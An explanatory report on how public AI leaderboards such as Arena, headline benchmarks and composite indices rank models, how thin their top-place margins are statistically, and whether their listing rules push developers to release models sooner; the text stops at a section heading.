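# Public AI leaderboards as a pressure to release models quickly

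## What AI leaderboards are and who runs them

An AI leaderboard is a public, regularly updated list that ranks AI models by a score. Most of the ranked models are large language models, the systems behind chatbots like ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, but there are now also leaderboards for models that make images and video. Developers, the companies and groups that train and release these models, use the lists as advertising. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google routinely cite their rank on the best-known leaderboard, Arena, when they announce a new model, according to The Next Web's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026). Ranks are also convenient for everyone else, since few buyers have time to try dozens of models.

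### Three kinds of ranking

Arena ranks models using a large number of votes from visitors, who put their own questions to two unnamed models and pick the better answer. It has almost no competitors in crowdsourced comparison. Yupp, which The Next Web describes as the only other startup doing it, shut down in March 2026 after raising $33 million.

A headline benchmark is a fixed test whose score developers quote when they announce a model. One example is Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions with known answers. Subject experts wrote the questions for the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and Scale AI, a company that supplies training data. Another example, SWE-bench, tests whether a model can change code to resolve real bug reports and feature requests from open-source software projects. It checks each change by running the project's tests. A benchmark becomes a leaderboard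 when someone keeps a public table of the results.

Composite indices summarize several benchmarks in one number. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models independently, runs several benchmarks and combines the results into its Intelligence Index. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research group, fits a statistical model to results from many benchmarks to put AI models on a common scale, even if they were tested on different benchmarks.

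In *Chatbot Arena*, Arena's founders Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) sort benchmarks by whether the questions are fixed or fresh, and whether responses are scored against a known answer or by human preference. They write that fixed questions with known answers are the most common, partly because such tests are inexpensive to run and anyone can repeat them. But they object that the questions can leak into the data used to train later models, which spoils the test, and that much of what people ask a chatbot has no single right answer. Arena instead uses fresh questions and human preferences.

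| Kind of ranking | Who writes the questions | What settles the score | Who can produce the number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd votes (Arena) | Users, as they go | Users' preferences | Arena, once enough people have voted |
| Headline benchmark (Humanity's Last Exam, SWE-bench) | The test's makers, in advance | Known answers or software tests | Anyone with access to the model and the test, including the developer |
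| Composite index (Artificial Analysis, Epoch AI) | The makers of the underlying tests | A formula applied to several results | The index's publisher |

The last column probably matters most for the timing of releases. A developer can run SWE-bench in-house on a model that no outsider has seen and print the score in the launch announcement. It can't produce an Arena score this way, because that score is based on votes from outside users, who need access to the model. Composite indices fall in between, because their publishers can use published results or run the tests themselves, and a developer may give them access before launch.

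### One battle on Arena

A battle is a single comparison on Arena. A user types a question into an empty text box, and the site sends it to two models and shows their answers side by side without the models' names. Chiang and colleagues deliberately chose not to suggest questions, so that people would make varied and realistic requests.

The user reads both answers and votes. In the example on a 2024 conference poster by Chiang and colleagues, the first answer misreads the question, the second is correct and well organised, and the user votes for the second. Users can also vote for a tie or for "both are bad". A user who can't decide yet may keep chatting with both models until one seems better, but in the data up to January 2024 the average conversation lasted only 1.3 turns. The average prompt was about 95 tokens long (a token is a word or a piece of one).

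The site reveals which models wrote the answers only after the user votes, because a user who knew that one answer came from a famous company might vote for the company. Votes cast after the reveal don't count towards the ranking, as Arena's *FAQ* explains. Votes from a second mode, in which users choose the two models themselves, don't count either, and a third mode, plain chat with one model, has no voting. Since a user could also ask a model who made it, Chiang and colleagues filter out conversations that contain the names of models or companies. After the vote, the site draws a new pair of models and adds the vote to the statistical calculation of each model's Arena score.

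Battles work differently on some of the newer boards. In the web development version, a user asks for something like a calculator or a to-do list and tries two working applications before voting, according to *LMArena*, Zhang's company profile for the research arm of the investment firm Contrary.

Each vote records a preference, which might reflect a careful check of the answer or just a liking for its tone. Chiang and colleagues found good agreement between crowd votes and those of expert raters, which is decent evidence that voters weren't choosing at random or falling for nonsense. But this agreement doesn't show whether a model is safe to release. A user who votes for the nicer of two dinner recipes learns nothing about how the same model would respond to someone who wanted help breaking into a computer network.

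Occasionally the revealed name is a code name, so the user still can't tell which model it is. In the summer of 2025 an image model called "nano-banana" appeared in battles, and in late August Arena's blog identified it as Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image. Developers use such tests to try out unreleased models.

### From student project to company

Arena began in April 2023 as Chatbot Arena, a side project of students and researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, who worked with colleagues elsewhere under the name LMSYS. It later became LMArena and took its present name in January 2026. *Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Sheng and colleagues, 2023), the launch post, ranked nine models on 4,700 votes from about one week. Vicuna, a chatbot that LMSYS had trained itself, came first, and a model from Stability AI came last. All nine were open-source models that were already available, so nobody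 could have rushed a release to get onto that first leaderboard.

The site added commercial models almost immediately. By January 2024 it had about 240,000 votes from some 90,000 users, on more than 50 models, including OpenAI's GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. Chiang and colleagues note that daily votes, usually between one and two thousand at that time, jumped whenever they added new models or updated the leaderboard. In a later post marking two years of rankings, Arena said its users had clearly and persistently asked for frequent access to the best and newest models, and that it shows those models more often in battles for that reason.

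By the end of June 2026, Arena had reported on its blog over 82 million votes, more than 700 million conversations and more than 10 million monthly users. There are far fewer votes than conversations, so much of the activity on the site doesn't affect the ranking. Many users may just want free access to good models.

Arena has meanwhile grown from one leaderboard to many. According to Zhang, it opened a web development board in December 2024 and one for search-assisted answers in March 2025. The site's 2026 menu shows an overall ranking and twelve others, including text, web development, documents, search, image generation, image editing, three kinds of video work, and agents, which are models that carry out tasks with many steps. A single launch can therefore produce several ranks. In autumn 2026, Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* recorded Google's Gemini 4 Argon joining the text, agent and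 web development boards at the same time. A developer that ranks third in text may still be able to announce a first place on another board.

### Who pays

In its academic years, Arena relied on volunteers, university money and sponsorship, some of it from the venture capital firms Andreessen Horowitz and Lightspeed, Zhang reports. The project became a company in April 2025. Its announcement, *LMArena is Growing to Support our Community Platform* (2025), said the founders hadn't fully worked out a business model but thought they could sell neutral evaluation, which AI companies wanted "to speed up model development". The company raised $100 million in its first investment round that May.

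Arena launched the product in September 2025 as AI Evaluations. Businesses and developers pay for detailed analysis of how models perform with Arena's users. Annualized revenue reached $30 million by December and $100 million by June 2026, according to The Next Web. Arena's chief executive, Anastasios Angelopoulos, cautions there that customers pay for what they use, so the income doesn't recur automatically as a subscription would. Reuters reported a $150 million round in January 2026 that valued the company at $1.7 billion, about triple its valuation eight months earlier. According to *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026), on the investment news site HedgeCo.Net, Lightspeed and Khosla Ventures led the latest round in October, which raised $200 million at a valuation of $3.1 billion. Arena has now raised $450 million over three rounds.

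The developers that Arena ranks are also its primary customers, according to Zhang, who gives OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta as examples. Zhang says they use Arena for public comparison, competitive positioning and confidential tests before launch. Arena says that its ranking will never favour or disfavour any developer and that users' votes decide the outcome. That is a reasonable answer for individual votes, since voters don't know which developer's model wrote each answer. But it doesn't address Arena's control over the rules for listing models and how often each one appears.

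Arena's pricing may matter more for release timing than any suspicion of favouritism. If customers pay by use, Arena earns more when developers test more, which they do when they have new models coming. Arena attributed demand for its services to increased competition among developers in *Fueling the World's Most Trusted AI Evaluation Platform* (2026), its post on its January round. Because Arena benefits when developers compete to release models quickly, there is some reason to expect it not to slow them down, though this does not prove that it speeds them up.

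Similar ties exist elsewhere. Scale AI, which co-produced Humanity's Last Exam, sells developers the human labelling they use to refine their models. According to Zhang, Meta took a 49% stake in the company in June 2025. A fixed exam with known answers gives its operators less discretion than a live contest does, but someone still has to choose the questions.

### A model inside a company and a model in public

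When a developer finishes training a model, the model is a file of numbers, called weights, on the developer's own machines. Employees may work with it for weeks or months before outsiders hear of it. A public release makes the model available to anyone. The developer can publish the weights for download, open a programming interface (an API) through which other people's software can call the model, or put the model into a public app. Giving access only to a few chosen partners is not a public release, and some models are never made available more widely than that.

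In between, the developer typically refines the model, compares several variants, looks for faults and dangerous abilities, builds safeguards, finds enough computing power to serve customers and sets a launch date. Rushing some of these jobs could harm the public much more than rushing others. Spending a week less on checking whether the model helps people make weapons might do harm, while spending a week less on polishing the launch video would not.

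Code-named models on Arena are hard to classify as released or unreleased. Members of the public use them, but nobody can choose one, because the site assigns them at random and hides even the code name until after the vote. This report counts them as unreleased, as Arena does. In *Hello from LMArena* (2025), a post reintroducing the site to new users, the company says it ranks only models that are publicly released and will stay available for some time. A developer can therefore learn privately how its model compares with rivals, but has to release the model before the public sees a rank.

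This is where the suspicion of a pressure comes from. Does a public ranking shorten the time between having a model and releasing it?

The same post tells users that their votes have already changed how developers train models and which ones they release. Even if that is entirely right, it doesn't show that leaderboards make developers release models sooner. Developers could train towards voters' tastes and pick the variant that voters like best without changing any launch date. A ranking might even delay some releases, if a developer that expects to come fourth holds its model back to improve it further. Rankings could therefore speed up releases or slow them down, and the effect could well differ between a developer that is about to take first place and one that has just lost it.

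The time between a model being ready and its release is also hard to observe. The release date is public, but the date the model was ready usually isn't. Readiness is also partly a matter of judgement, so a company's safety and sales teams may give different dates. If a model appears in battles under a code name, a working version existed by then, but this doesn't show whether the developer would otherwise have waited longer to release it.

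## How votes become a score, and how small the leads are

Arena scores AI models using the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method from 1952 that gives each contestant one strength number. The difference between two of these numbers predicts how often one contestant will beat the other. Arena can't rank models by the share of battles they win because they face different opponents. A model that wins half its battles against strong rivals may be better than one that wins 60% against weak ones.

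### From votes to a score

If model A's Arena score is d points above model B's, the predicted probability that A wins a battle between them is:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A model is predicted to beat an opponent with the same score 50% of the time. A lead of 100 points raises that to 64%, and a lead of 400 raises it to 91%, or odds of ten to one. The predictions depend only on the difference between scores. Adding 1,000 points to every score would leave them unchanged, so a score of 1,500 has no meaning by itself.

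Arena works backwards from the votes to find the scores. It starts with any set of scores and uses the formula to compute how likely each past result was. Each battle adds a penalty equal to the negative logarithm of that probability, so surprising results add more than expected ones. Arena then adjusts all the scores together until the total penalty is as low as possible. Upsets therefore move the scores more than expected results do. Losing a battle that a model had a 90% chance of winning pushes its score down nearly twice as hard as losing an even match.

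The basic method handles only wins and losses, so ties need a workaround. According to *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025), Arena's code counts each win or loss twice and each tie as one win and one loss.

The scores can be used to compare two models that have never faced each other. Suppose A beats C in 60% of their battles, and B beats C in 55%. The formula puts A about 70 points above C and B about 35 points above C. A is then about 35 points above B and should beat it about 55% of the time. This is how a new model can be ranked among more than 400 models after a few thousand votes.

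Arena at first used the Elo system from chess, which adjusts both players' ratings after every game. Angelopoulos, Chiang and Patil (2024) explain in *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models* that ratings updated this way never settle on the true strengths, while ratings fitted to all the votes at once do, provided that true strengths exist.

In *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), Singh, Nan and colleagues consider Bradley–Terry the sounder method but stress that it depends on assumptions. One assumption, built into the formula, is that a single number can describe a model. If voters preferred A to B, B to C and C to A, no set of scores could reproduce those preferences, and the fitted scores would be a compromise. Chiang and colleagues calculate their margins of error in a way that stays valid for large samples even when the formula is only an approximation, but this doesn't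 make one number a full description of a model.

### What Arena corrects for

Some models appear in far more battles than others. Arena gives less weight to common kinds of battle, which keeps the scores unbiased no matter how often each model appears, according to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*. But the weighting can't supply missing votes. Arena reported that improving the weighting in July 2025 widened the margins of error and produced more ties.

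Voters also like long, neatly formatted answers. In August 2024 the Arena team introduced "style control", which tries to separate this taste from the quality of the content. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, measured how the two answers in each battle differed in length and in the number of headers, bold passages and lists. They then added these differences to the fit, which estimates a strength for length just as it does for each model. Any advantage it attributes to length no longer counts towards a model's score.

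The length measure is the difference in length between the two answers divided by their combined length. A gap of 20 tokens therefore scores 0.02 when the answers are 520 and 500 tokens long, but 0.33 when they are 40 and 20. Length had by far the largest effect of the four features. With the correction on, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini, two small models, dropped below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially.

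Li and colleagues acknowledge that an answer may be long because it explains its reasoning, and that the correction then takes away credit the model deserved. They had only observed votes, and suggest randomised experiments to settle the matter. In August 2025, Arena made uncorrected scores the default on its search board after noticing that style affected votes differently there.

In March 2026, Arena began turning 10% of its plain chats into battles between two randomly drawn models. It found that voters in these battles favoured the answer on the left, and also favoured models from the same developer as the model used earlier in the conversation. Arena added a term for each bias to the fit before it started counting these votes in May.

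Before calculating scores, Arena also discards some votes. It limits repeats of very common prompts, which it said in July 2025 removed around 10% of votes. It later began removing voters with statistically abnormal patterns.

These steps all seem reasonable, but they are judgment calls. When the leaders are a few points apart, a defensible change to the list of style features could plausibly change which model ranks first.

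### The standings in November 2026

In the week of 16–22 November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 models held the first three places on Arena's overall text leaderboard. The scores and vote counts below come from *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly roundup of Arena's rankings by the Chinese technology news site IT之家. The last column is calculated from the scores using the Bradley–Terry formula.

| Rank | Model | Developer | Arena score | Votes | How often first place should beat it |
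|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gemini 4 Carbon | Google | 1527 ±10 | 4,262 | – |
| 2 | Gemini 4 Argon | Google | 1520 ±5 | 27,193 | 51.0% |
| 3 | Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 1513 ±9 | 5,555 | 52.0% |
| 4 | Muse Wonder | Meta | 1511 ±6 | 16,158 | 52.3% |
| 5 | Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 1506 ±6 | 18,286 | 53.0% |
| 6 | Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | 1504 ±4 | 45,315 | 53.3% |
| 7 | Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 1503 ±9 | 5,216 | 53.4% |

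So if 100 people compared Carbon with Argon and each chose a winner, the expected result would be about 51 to 49. For Carbon against the seventh-placed model, it would be about 53 to 47. Someone who used both models for an afternoon would be unlikely to notice such a difference. The fit counts a tie as half a win for each model, so the true shares among votes that chose a winner are probably a few tenths of a percentage point further from 50%.

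Carbon's 4,262 votes, counted across all its opponents, are too few to confirm a lead of one percentage point over Argon. With n direct votes between two evenly matched models, chance alone moves the result by up to about 98/√n percentage points either way in 95% of cases. A gap of one percentage point therefore exceeds chance variation only with roughly 9,500 direct votes or more. Even with 9,500, a real lead of that size would be detected only about half the time. Detecting it four times in five would take around 19,000.

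Indirect comparisons let Arena estimate Carbon's score to within 10 points. The figure after the ± marks a 95% confidence interval, the range of scores compatible with the votes so far. Carbon's interval runs from 1517 to 1537 and Argon's from 1515 to 1525, so most of Argon's lies inside Carbon's. If the two errors are independent, Carbon's lead is 7 points, give or take 11, so Argon could be slightly better.

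Carbon's lead was small enough that about 40 voters choosing the other answer would have erased it. This estimate ignores the weighting and assumes that Carbon's opponents were about as strong as Carbon.

These intervals narrow slowly, because halving one takes about four times as many votes. A rank is therefore least certain in its first weeks, when it is most likely to be in the news. Arena requires at least 1,000 votes to list a model. Claude Opus 4.6, which joined the board in February 2026, had reached ±3 by November with more than 84,000 votes.

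### What an ordered list does to small gaps

Arena used to show these near-ties as ties. Under the rule Chiang and colleagues described, a model's rank was one plus the number of models whose confidence intervals lay entirely above its own. Models with overlapping intervals therefore often shared a rank, and in October 2025 LMArena's *Text Arena* (2025) still showed more than one model at number one.

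Arena has since changed this. Each model now has a unique "raw rank", its place in the order of scores. A second column, the "rank spread", gives the best and worst ranks that the confidence intervals allow. Arena argues that this is easier to interpret and reflects uncertainty more accurately. That's true for a careful reader, because the spread includes a worst case, which the old rank left out. But the list is sorted by raw rank, and that is the number people quote.

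The range of ranks compatible with the votes can be wide. On Arena's mid-November board, it was 1st to 3rd for each of the top two models and 1st to 8th for the third. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, ranked 24th, with a range of 9th to 50th.

News reports mostly give the single number. When Carbon first appeared, the IT之家 headline said it had taken the top spot, but the article explained that its 4-point lead over Argon was within the margin of error and the two were level. A week later, the headline had Neon entering in third place, and the article said it had pushed out Muse Wonder, which was two points behind. Both articles noted that gaps within the margin of error count as ties, but people who read only the headlines would have learned of a winner and a third place. In early September, IT之家 had likewise reported that Claude Fable 5 kept first place, with a lead of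 two points.

Meta's Muse Wonder scored 1511 in both weeks of November, yet it slipped from third to fourth. Under the old rule it would have shared first place in the earlier week, since its rank spread began at 1. Meta could therefore lose a place it might have advertised without its model getting any worse. The differences were smaller still further down, where places seven to ten were within two points of each other. Fable 5.2 was seventh in IT之家's table but eighth on Arena's own page for 22 November, where its score was one point lower.

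Two scores can differ by a statistically clear margin even when their intervals overlap slightly, so an overlap does not always mean a tie. Carbon leads Neon by about 14 points, give or take 13, which is just enough to be statistically clear although their intervals overlap. Voters also very probably preferred Carbon to the seventh-placed model. The votes support some of the order at the top, but much less of it than a reader might infer from the consecutive ranks.

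Because the gaps are small, a developer that adds ten points, either by improving its model or by choosing the best of several variants, could move from fifth place to third.

### How few votes can change the leader

Huang and colleagues tested how much first place depends on individual votes by looking for the smallest group of votes whose removal would change the top model. They used a public set of 57,477 Arena votes from a time when versions of GPT-4 led the board. Because trying every possible group would take far too long, they estimated how much each vote contributed to the gap between two closely ranked models, removed the votes that contributed most, and reran the full fit to check that the order had changed.

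Removing just two votes, 0.003% of the total, swapped first and second place, which were held by two preview versions of GPT-4. In both battles, a GPT-4 preview had lost to a much weaker model, in one case Vicuna-13B. Upsets like these weigh heavily in a Bradley–Terry fit. One user had asked how to package Python code, and the other had asked for ideas for C++ projects to put on a CV. The researchers later had GPT-5.1 compare the answers, and it rated GPT-4's answer higher each time. Removing three votes changed which models were in the top five.

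Huang and colleagues also tested the older ranks based on confidence intervals, which held up only slightly better. Removing 29 votes changed the group of models sharing first place. So few votes were needed partly because the top two models were almost equal. When the second-placed model was excluded from the data, changing the leader took the removal of 38 votes. With the second- to fifth-placed models excluded, it took 63, still only about 0.1% of the data.

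| Data | Votes or games | Removals that changed first place | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arena, text | 57,477 | 2 | 0.003% |
| NBA basketball | 109,892 | 17 | 0.015% |
| Arena, images as input | 29,845 | 28 | 0.09% |
| Arena, web development | 10,501 | 18 | 0.17% |
| Arena, search | 24,469 | 61 | 0.25% |
| MT-bench, human judges | 3,355 | 92 | 2.7% |

MT-bench, the most robust of these, has 80 carefully written questions, and its judges were mostly graduate students. Huang and colleagues think this may explain its robustness, though it also compared only six models, which probably left larger gaps between their scores. The basketball row is a reason not to be too alarmed. Removing 17 of almost 110,000 games changes the top team in the same kind of fit, yet few people think basketball results are meaningless.

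Their method looks for the most damaging set of votes to remove, and votes don't go missing that way by accident. When the researchers removed a random 1% of the text votes, about 575 of them, the leader stayed first in 77 of 100 trials. On every other dataset, the leader stayed first in all 100. The finding is best read as a measure of how close the top two were to a tie, not as evidence that Arena's scores are arbitrary. The data are from early in Arena's history, but the top of the board was also close in November 2026, when the leader had fewer than 5,000 votes.

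### Large differences are stable

The scores change little. Between early September and late November 2026, Claude Fable 5 went from 1507 to 1504 while its vote count rose from about 27,000 to 45,000. Claude Opus 4.6 went from 1505 to 1503 and Claude Opus 4.7 from 1502 to 1501. The later scores include most of the earlier votes, so they aren't fully independent, but thousands of new voters evidently agreed with the earlier ones. Arena's overhaul of its data filters in January 2026 barely changed the rankings either.

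The order is hard to dispute when models' scores are far apart. On the mid-November board, the leader was 87 points above 100th place and 152 points above 200th, so it would be expected to win 62% and 71% of its battles against those models. With margins of error mostly below 10 points, no plausible set of missing votes would reverse that order. The two GPT-4 previews from the study by Huang and colleagues were still next to each other in November, at 283rd and 284th out of 427 models, far behind the leaders.

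Some leads at the top are large. On the web development board that month, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 1824, 55 points above Gemini 4 Carbon, enough to win about 58% of their battles. On the text board, Carbon led Fable 5.2 by 24 points. Arena's separate boards can show real differences between models that an overall rank hides, but each board also has fewer votes. On Arena's page for one narrower category, the leading model scored 1564 ±25, based on 605 votes.

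Arena is a good way for a buyer to find out whether a model is among the best twenty, or clearly better than last year's. First place brings a model publicity, but its lead is often too small for the votes to show that it is better than the model in second.

### Headline benchmarks have sampling error too

A fixed test uses a limited number of questions instead of votes, and a different set of equally good questions would give a slightly different score. If a model answers a share p of n questions correctly, the standard error, or typical size of this chance variation, is √(p(1−p)/n). On a 500-question test, a score of 80% has a standard error of 1.8 percentage points and a 95% confidence interval of about 76.5% to 83.5%.

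If a rival scores 81% on the same test, it leads by five questions. The comparison is somewhat more precise than the two separate intervals suggest, because both models answered the same questions, and those that both got right or both got wrong don't affect the gap. Suppose only one model was right on 55 of the questions, the rival on 30 and the other model on 25. That is like getting 30 heads in 55 coin tosses. The lead is one percentage point, give or take about three. If the models kept disagreeing at the same rate, showing that a one-point lead wasn't luck would take around 4,200 questions.

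A fixed test has no sampling error if all that matters is which model did better on those 500 questions, and by that measure the rival won. Khosravi and Huo (2026), in *Rank Confidence Sequences*, treat this case separately from one in which the questions represent a wider population. Launch announcements generally imply the second case, since hardly anyone buys a model to answer the questions on a particular test.

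Khosravi and Huo are mainly concerned with people who keep checking a ranking while results are still coming in. An ordinary 95% confidence interval limits the risk of error for one look, after a number of questions fixed in advance. Each further look adds another chance of error, and people tend to stop when the result seems decisive. Khosravi and Huo simulated six equally accurate models and checked the ranking 200 times as the scores came in. Standard methods, which should make a false statement about the ranks in at most 5% of runs, did so in 30% to 51%. Their own method requires stronger evidence before one model is judged better than another, which keeps the risk below a chosen limit however often anyone looks.

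The simulation used fixed tests, but the same logic applies to Arena, where the board changes as votes arrive and readers check it every week. Anyone who announces a model's lead in the first week it appears is more likely to be reporting a lucky run than the published margin of error implies.

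## Listing rules that tie a rank to a public release

Arena ranks only publicly released models. Under its policy, a model qualifies if it is available as open weights, through a public API with clear prices and documentation, or through a public service like ChatGPT or the Gemini app. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave only to selected partners in spring 2026, has no entry in Arena's changelog.

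### The early-release route

By April 2026 Arena had added a way to get a rank shortly before release. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), the version of its policy dated 30 April, sets these steps:

1. The developer promises publicly, for example in a blog post, that the model will be open to everyone no later than two weeks after Arena publishes its score.
2. The developer confirms in writing that the version Arena tested is identical to the one it will release.
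3. Arena's visitors can now pick the model by name in direct chat, the site's plain one-model mode. Arena adds the score to the leaderboard and marks it as preliminary.
4. The developer opens the model to the public within the two weeks. If it doesn't, Arena removes the model until it can test the public version.
5. The developer keeps access open for at least 30 days. Arena removes the model if access ends sooner, or if the released version turns out to differ from the tested one.

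The route lets a developer get a rank before releasing the model, but it also sets a deadline for the release, which the ordinary rule doesn't. If a tester finds a serious fault on day ten, the developer has to fix it in four days, release the model with the fault, or publicly lose its place on the leaderboard.

Losing a place on the leaderboard isn't a heavy penalty, because the model can return once it is public and has about 1,000 new votes, and nobody retracts the headlines from the first two weeks. Breaking a public promise to waiting customers would probably hurt the developer more.

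### Gemini 4 Argon's thirteen days

Google's Gemini 4 Argon is the closest match to this timetable. On 30 September 2026, Google announced that the model was "rolling out soon" (Kavukcuoglu, *Gemini 4 Argon*, 2026). Mills (2026) reported in *Google unveils long-awaited Gemini 4* that only a small group of cybersecurity partners had it. Arena nevertheless put Argon on three leaderboards that day. Google opened the model to everyone on 13 October, 13 days after the listing and one day before the two-week limit (second post titled *Gemini 4 Argon*, 2026).

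Arena's changelog doesn't record which route Argon took. Early release would have let anyone use Argon in Arena's direct chat from the first day, but Schenck (2026), in *Google pulls back the curtain to tease Gemini 4 Argon*, told readers that they couldn't try the model yet. This is some evidence against early release, though Schenck may not have known about direct chat, or Arena may have applied its rule loosely.

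Schenck also reported that Google would widen access once it was convinced that Argon was robust enough. If Google did use the early-release route, it had to meet both that condition and Arena's, and only Arena's had a date. That doesn't show that Google cut any checks short. Two weeks between a partner preview and a general release is not unusual, and Google may have planned it without considering Arena.

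### How the rule changed

Arena has had some form of this rule since 1 March 2024. LMArena said in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, its reply to the paper by Singh, Nan and colleagues, that it had always published results only for publicly available models. The details differ across four versions of the policy.

| Version | What counts as public | Rank before release? | Minimum access |
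|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 (text of 31 May) | Open weights, an API or a service, "accessible to other third parties" | No | Two weeks on Arena's site |
| Mid-2025 | The same three, "generally available to the public" | No | Two weeks on Arena's site |
| 30 April 2026 | The same three | Yes, for up to two weeks | 30 days |
| Later in 2026 | The same three, but "global" and "generally accessible" | Yes, for up to two weeks | 30 days |

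Under the policy that LMSYS (2024) published, a developer could ask to see its model's score privately one day before the score went on the leaderboard. LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy* of mid-2025 no longer included this option.

The written statement that the two versions are identical addresses a problem Arena had in April 2025, when Meta's Llama 4 was listed on the board as "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental". In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), Arena said Meta should have made it clearer that this was a customized model, optimized for human preference. Arena promised to update its policies and added the version Meta had released for download. In its mid-2025 policy text, Arena still did not ask developers for a statement that the versions are identical. In the April 2026 text it does, but only from developers that use the early-release route.

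The last version in the table is undated but almost certainly newer than the April text, because it covers Arena's agent mode, which the April text doesn't mention and whose leaderboard opened on 4 June. It also tightens the 30-day condition for early releases. In April the developer had to keep the model accessible to Arena, but Arena now asks for access through one of the three public channels.

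Arena did not explain in its changelog why it added "global". One plausible reason is the suspension of Claude Fable 5. On 12 June 2026 the US government applied export controls that required Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using the model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended access for all users, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). If it had been able to check, it might have kept Fable 5 open to Americans only. A model with that restriction could arguably count as public under the April wording, but not under the new one. The timing fits, though Arena could equally have had in mind apps that admit users from only one country, or models like Mythos Preview.

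The suspension also tested the 30-day condition, under which Arena removes a model whose API isn't accessible for at least 30 days after launch. Anthropic had released Fable 5 on 9 June, according to a notice reproduced by Willison (2026), so the model had been public for three days when access ended. The changelog shows no removal, although Arena records retired models elsewhere. It does show that Arena added Fable 5 to the search board on 15 June, during the suspension. Anthropic restored access on 1 July, and on 12 July Arena restarted the model's scores on four boards, counting only votes from 1 July onwards.

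Leniency was reasonable here, since Anthropic hadn't chosen to withdraw the model. A voluntary withdrawal would be a harder case. The 30-day condition stops a developer from releasing a model briefly to get a rank, but it also penalizes one that discovers a danger in the second week and withdraws the model. The penalty is presumably small next to the lost sales, but it discourages developers from withdrawing dangerous models.

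### A rank on launch day

Google released Gemini 3 on 18 November 2025 (Goldman, 2025, *Google releases its heavily hyped Gemini 3 AI in a sweeping rollout*). The same day, Arena added Gemini 3 Pro to its text, vision and web development boards.

This is possible because Arena can collect votes on an unreleased model under a code name and publish the score, marked preliminary, once the model is released. OpenAI's GPT-5 appeared in battles as "summit", according to Wikipedia's article *Arena (AI platform)*, and Arena added it to three boards on 7 August 2025, the day OpenAI released it. In December 2025, TestingCatalog described two code-named Google models, Fierce Falcon and Ghost Falcon, in *Google tests Gemini 3 Flash model on LM Arena*, and guessed that one might be Gemini 3 Flash. Arena listed Gemini 3 Flash on three boards on 17 December.

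Without a head start, a model usually needs more than a day to collect enough votes. By 22 November, 53 days after its listing, Argon had 27,193 votes on the text board, or about 510 a day. At that rate, a model needs about two days to reach the minimum of 1,000. Arena can speed this up by showing new models more often, which may be how Fable 5 got onto five boards one day after its release.

Gemini 4 Neon had 5,555 text votes on 22 November. *Gemini 4 系列包揽 Arena 文本榜前三* (杨, 2026), a report published on the Chinese technology site DoNews, dates the model's debut to 19 November. If all the votes came after launch, that would mean at least 1,400 a day, so it seems more likely that many came earlier. But the date may be wrong, since the same report dates Anthropic's release of Claude Opus 5.5 to four days after Arena listed it.

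Many models wait longer for a text rank. A model normally has to be public before it can join any Arena board, so it waits at least as long between release and a text rank as it does between its first board and the text board. The dates below come from Arena's changelog and, for November, from a copy of it in Releasebot's *Arena AI Release Notes* (2026). They don't distinguish between versions of a model that were set to reason for different lengths of time.

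| Model | First board (2026) | Text board (2026) | Days between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 2 September | 2 September | 0 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 2 September | 2 September | 0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 30 September | 30 September | 0 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 18 November | 19 November | 1 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 23 September | 25 September | 2 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 5 September | 11 September | 6 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 9 November | 19 November | 10 |
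| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 23 October | 9 November | 17 |

A developer that wants to include its model's text rank in the launch announcement has to arrange tests in advance. Otherwise, it may wait two weeks or more for a rank, and by then the press is often covering another model.

### Leaderboards that don't require a release

Other rankings are less strict. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) appeared on 30 September, the day Google announced the model. It gave Argon 53 points on the Intelligence Index, level with GPT-6 Astra, under a headline that put Google back among the top three labs. It also noted that only selected users had access. Artificial Analysis' charts carry a "Not publicly available" label, which appears on its model page, *Gemini 4 Argon (high)*. Google got a favourable comparison from an independent tester 13 days before most people could use the model.

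Epoch AI's index lists each model's score, its release date and how people can get it, for example through an API or as open weights. This doesn't show whether Epoch would refuse to list a model that nobody outside its developer could use. Access hardly matters on SWE-bench, since developers can run the test themselves.

ARC Prize, a nonprofit, runs the ARC-AGI tests, in which a model must work out the rules behind puzzles made of coloured grids. It keeps some puzzles private and tests models on them itself, so a developer has to give ARC Prize access to a model but doesn't have to release it to the public. Particle News reported that Google introduced Gemini 3.1 Pro with a verified score of 77.1% on ARC-AGI-2, the second version of the test.

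The best-known example is OpenAI's o3, a model trained to reason at length before it answers. OpenAI announced it on 20 December 2024, and ARC Prize published results the same day. On the first version of ARC-AGI, o3 scored 75.7% within the test's cost limit and 87.5% with far more computing power, while GPT-4o had scored about 5%. OpenAI got publicity for a record score without having to release the model. It invited outside safety researchers to apply for early access and released o3 on 16 April 2025, 117 days after announcing it.

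The public couldn't check the result in the meantime, and the o3 released in April was a different model from the one tested in December. ARC Prize tested the released version at its medium reasoning setting, and it scored 53%. The two results aren't directly comparable, because the December runs used much more computing power. But a customer who remembered the December headlines would have expected too much from the released model.

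Arena's rule would have kept o3 unranked until April 2025. Under the 2026 rules, OpenAI could have received a rank for o3 two weeks earlier, but only if it confirmed that the tested and released models were the same.

### Verification and its price

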